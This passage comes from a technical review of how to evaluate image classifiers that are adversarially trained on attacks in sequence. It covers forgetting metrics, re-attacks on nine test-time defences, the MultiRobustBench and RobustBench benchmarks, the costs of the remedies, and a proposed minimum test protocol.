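Forgetting is the difference between two such scores, so weak tests can distort it in either direction. Suppose a model scores 50% on stored examples just after learning an attack and 48% at the end, while its true robust accuracy falls from 45% to 20% (invented figures). Measured forgetting would be 2 points instead of 25. If only the first score is inflated, measured forgetting is too high, as may have happened in Cai and colleagues' results on house numbers.

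The attacker's knowledge matters more than the other columns because readers can't adjust for it afterwards. They can calculate a different average or the union accuracy if they have the results for each image. But if a model was tested only on stored examples, measuring its accuracy against an attacker who adapts requires running a new attack on the final model.

### Nine defences attacked again

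The best precedent is *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022). The researchers tested nine defences that run an iterative calculation for each incoming image, either to clean the image or to adjust the network. They gave the attacker full knowledge of each defence and chose a suitable attack for it. They also attacked the underlying network without its defence, to see whether the defence added any robustness.

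The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ noise of 8/255. The last column compares the classification time per image with that of the underlying network.

| What the defence does | First reported | After the new attack | Network without the defence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes noise with a generative model (ADP) | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Makes predictions agree on altered copies | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
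| Corrects features layer by layer (CLC, at 2/255) | 34.5%* | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Applies one learned correction step | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Uses a detector to clean the image (AID-purifier) | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Passes features through a differential equation (SODEF) | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Restores patterns typical of natural images | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
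| Moves the image to weaken wrong predictions | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Moves the image to strengthen the current prediction | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |

*The original paper reported 50%, and Croce and colleagues measured 34.5% when they repeated its test.

All nine defences scored lower than first reported, and four lost more than half their accuracy. Four others slightly weakened an already robust network.

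The tests of CLC show how much the attacker's access matters. Its developers attacked the underlying classifier and fed the resulting images to the defended system. They argued that a direct attack was infeasible because the gradients were too hard to calculate. Croce and colleagues approximated the gradients using only the last pass through the corrected network. With the same 20 steps of PGD, accuracy fell from 34.5% to 9.5%, and a stronger version of PGD cut it to 5.6%.

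Another mistake came from AutoAttack's default settings. When the attack fails, or when the source network already misclassifies the image, the program returns the original image. Testing a second network on this output therefore means testing it partly on clean images. SODEF scored 60.9% on AutoAttack examples transferred from its underlying network using its developers' method. It scored 52.2% when Croce and colleagues transferred PGD examples that always contained noise.

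The same default may explain why several models in the tests of DDeR and SSEAT were more accurate under AutoAttack than under weaker attacks. If the researchers prepared the AutoAttack images against another network, some of the images may have had no added noise. AutoAttack also stops changing an image once the network misclassifies it, and an image that only just fools one network often fails to fool another.

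The CAD paper uses CLC and ADP as baselines. It reports 71.8% to 77.2% for ADP across nine attacks on ImageNet-100, far above the 33.7% that Croce and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. This gap is a reason to distrust the higher figures, though it does not measure their error because the datasets differ. The CAD paper cites Croce and colleagues' 2022 study to support defences that keep adapting, but its main tests do not include the direct attack that the study recommends.

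None of the nine defences learned attacks in sequence, so the robustness they lost doesn't predict how much CAD, SSEAT or DDeR would lose. Their results do show that a large gain in robustness against an attacker who ignores the defence can disappear when the attacker takes the defence into account.

Results from November 2026 support the same conclusion. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked four simple detectors of adversarial images, optimizing each attack against the detector's score. The detectors missed 97% to 100% of the successful adversarial images. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained their own detector, a second network that checks the classifier's answer, on attacks aimed at both networks. Under ℓ∞ attacks, it missed 51% to 57% and wrongly rejected about 5% of clean images. In a CIFAR-10 ablation, removing this adaptive training raised the share it missed from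 53.8% to 99.8%.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained their detector once, using only ℓ∞ noise, and an ℓ2 attack got past it about 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Continual robust training aims to close such a gap without losing the ℓ∞ protection. Vashagh and Razavi-Far mention that method in one background sentence, as a way to handle evolving adversaries without repeatedly rebuilding a model, but they don't test it or discuss forgetting. They suggest training on several norms as future work.

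### Benchmarks

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest public benchmark of robustness to several attacks. It covers 16 published CIFAR-10 models, each tested on nine types of attack at 20 strengths, for a total of 2,880 evaluations. The attacks include three kinds of noise, StAdv, ReColor, elastic deformations, changes that imitate image compression, and changes limited by a measure of perceived similarity.

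Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so the benchmark compares each model with a specialist. For attack P, acc*(P) is the accuracy of a small network, a ResNet-18, that trained on that attack alone. The competitiveness ratio averages a model's scores relative to the specialists':

$$\mathrm{CR}_{avg}(h) = 100 \times \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{P \in K} \frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}$$

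K is the set of attacks and acc(h, P) is the accuracy of model h under attack P. A model with 30% accuracy on an attack where the specialist has 50% gets a ratio of 60. A worst-case version takes the lowest ratio instead of the average. The ratio can exceed 100 because a larger network can be more accurate than the small specialist.

The best average was 67.76, but the best worst-case ratio was only 3.30. This ratio means that on at least one attack the model had about a thirtieth of the specialist's accuracy, not that its accuracy was 3.30%. The ratio also differs from union accuracy because it treats each attack separately.

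A second measure, the stability constant, is how sharply accuracy changes between an attack used in training and another of similar difficulty. It is the change in accuracy divided by the change in difficulty, so it can be very large when the two attacks are almost equally difficult. Among the top three models on each leaderboard, it ranges from 1.75 to 5,823.

MultiRobustBench scores finished models and has no stages, updates or order of attacks, so it cannot show whether a low score on StAdv comes from forgetting or from never having learned to resist that attack. Its framework includes a "knowledge set" of attacks that a developer can use in training, and the 2025 work on continual robust training let that set grow over time. Running the benchmark after every update would make it a sequential test, though Dai and colleagues note that evaluation already takes a lot of computation.

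In the same paper, as networks trained for longer on a single perceptual attack, their average ratio rose but their worst-case ratio fell, because they became less resistant to elastic deformations. This matters for measuring forgetting because a network can lose resistance to an attack even when no new attack is added to its training.

*RobustBench* (2020) scores finished models on an open leaderboard for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, shares more than 80 robust models and accepts evaluations with adaptive attacks. It excludes networks with zero gradients, random behaviour or optimization at test time, because standard attacks can fail on them. MultiRobustBench has similar restrictions. Standard attacks could fail on DDeR's choice between routers for the same reason.

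There appears to be no shared benchmark for image classifiers that learn attacks in sequence. The nearest comparison from 2026, *OpenEvoShield*, tests defences for groups of cooperating language-model agents against prompt injection, tool misuse and poisoned memory, and includes a baseline that adapts with EWC. It measures successful attacks, successful defences, false alarms and detection of new attack types. The non-continual baselines train only on data from the first phase while the continual ones keep learning, so a continual baseline's higher score may come from seeing more attacks as well as from forgetting less.

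There is no common test, so each group working on images chooses its own attacks and baselines. For baselines, Zhou and Hua added general continual learning methods to adversarial training, while CAD's developers used methods for learning new classes. Wang and colleagues compared DDeR with SSEAT and with ordinary adversarial training methods, which they fine-tuned on the attacks with a penalty for departing from the old model's outputs. The SHIELD paper reprinted AIR's scores. None of these groups ran AIR, SSEAT, CAD and continual robust training on the same sequence with the same attacker.

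### What each remedy needs and costs

| Remedy | Code for old attacks | Stored data | Earlier network | Added parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | No | No | Old weights and their importance | No |
| LFL | No | No | Yes | No |
| Frozen features | No | No | No separate copy | No |
| AIR | No | No | Yes | No |
| SSEAT | No | 1,000 images | Yes | No |
| Batch mixing, sampled or worst-attack replay | Yes | No | No | No |
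| ALR on the newest attack | No | No | No | No |
| CAD | No | Class averages | Original classifier | Two networks, and new output classes for each attack |
| DDeR | No | Feature statistics | Copies of active experts | Experts, and a router and text vectors for each attack |

A developer who reruns an old attack does not have to store adversarial examples, but still needs labelled images to attack. A privacy rule that forbids keeping the training set would therefore rule out this kind of replay too. AIR and EWC need only labelled examples of the new attack.

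Replay does not always slow down an update. In the last stage on CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues spent 3.11 hours training on ReColor alone and 2.34 hours on sampled replay, probably because ReColor takes longer to run than some of the older attacks. Sampled replay was slower in the ℓ∞ stage, taking 2.27 hours compared with 1.57 for the new attack alone.

Joint training took 61.09 hours when it used the worst of the four attacks and 51.55 hours when it used all four for every image. Both figures count only the training up to the best pass through the data, whereas the update times count all ten passes, so the true gap between joint training and updating is at least as large as the reported one.

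Methods that reduce forgetting can lower accuracy on the new attack, by an amount that varies from stage to stage. After the ℓ∞ stage, the network trained only on the new attack scored 41.63% on it, compared with 33.38% for sampled replay and 36.90% for worst-attack replay. After the StAdv stage, sampled replay nearly matched the network trained only on the new attack (54.27% against 54.50%), and worst-attack replay scored 4 points higher. A single final score would not show this variation. When FGSM came last, AIR scored 8 points lower on it and EWC 15 points lower, but the score used for comparison was probably inflated.

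Clean accuracy also rises in some cases and falls in others. In the four-attack sequence, sampled replay lowered it by about 4 points and worst-attack replay by about 7, whereas SSEAT's replay raised it. CAD sends most clean images to its original classifier and reaches 88.1% on ImageNet-100, compared with 89.8% for that classifier alone, but it requires a second full-sized network.

The most detailed memory figures come from DDeR's experiments on ImageNet-1K, where peak training memory was 19.4 gigabytes for DDeR, 22.5 for standard adversarial training and 32.5 for SSEAT. Wang and colleagues attribute SSEAT's higher use to storing past samples. That can't be the main reason if the buffer held 1,000 images, as it did on CIFAR-10, because that many uncompressed input images would take up only about 0.15 gigabytes. SSEAT's old network and the extra passes through it are more likely causes.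 DDeR saves memory by keeping CLIP frozen.

### A minimum test protocol

These cases suggest a test that any study of sequential training could run.

1. Choose the attacks before training and include at least two that differ in kind, such as ℓ∞ noise and StAdv, because closely related attacks reveal little forgetting. Keep one attack out of training altogether.
2. After every stage, rerun every attack on the complete updated system, including any router, weighting network or rounding step. Where part of the system has no useful gradient, replace that part with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. If the system behaves randomly, average the gradient over several runs.
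3. Add an attack that uses no gradients, along with examples transferred from the underlying network and from earlier versions of the model. Make sure that failed attacks still return the altered image. Count an image as robust only if all these attempts fail.
4. Save the result for each image. Publish the full accuracy table, clean accuracy and union accuracy, both over the attacks seen so far and over the whole set.
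5. Repeat the sequence in several orders, each with a different first attack, and with several random seeds.
6. Train the same network jointly on all the attacks, with the same noise, blending and penalties as the sequential method, which the tests of AIR did not do.
7. Run two controls. One continues training on the old attack for as many passes as the update takes, which shows how much resistance fades without a new attack. The other skips the update, which shows whether the model had anything to learn from it.
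8. Report the time, memory and old material that each update needs.

Union accuracy cannot correct for weak attacks, as shown by the doubtful scores that Cai and colleagues obtained with rounded inputs. The second and third steps must therefore come before any of the metrics.

The 2025 work on continual robust training comes closest to this protocol. It includes the full table, union accuracy, two orders, a joint-training reference and attacks on each updated network. It lacks repeated runs of the main sequence, the first control and a gradient-free version of StAdv.

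With four attacks and two orders, the accuracy tables require 32 attack runs per method, compared with four for a single final test. Evaluators can save time by using 1,000 test images, as Croce and colleagues did for most of their defences. At 40% accuracy, the margin of error is then about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to detect most of the losses in these studies but too large to rank two remedies that differ by one point.
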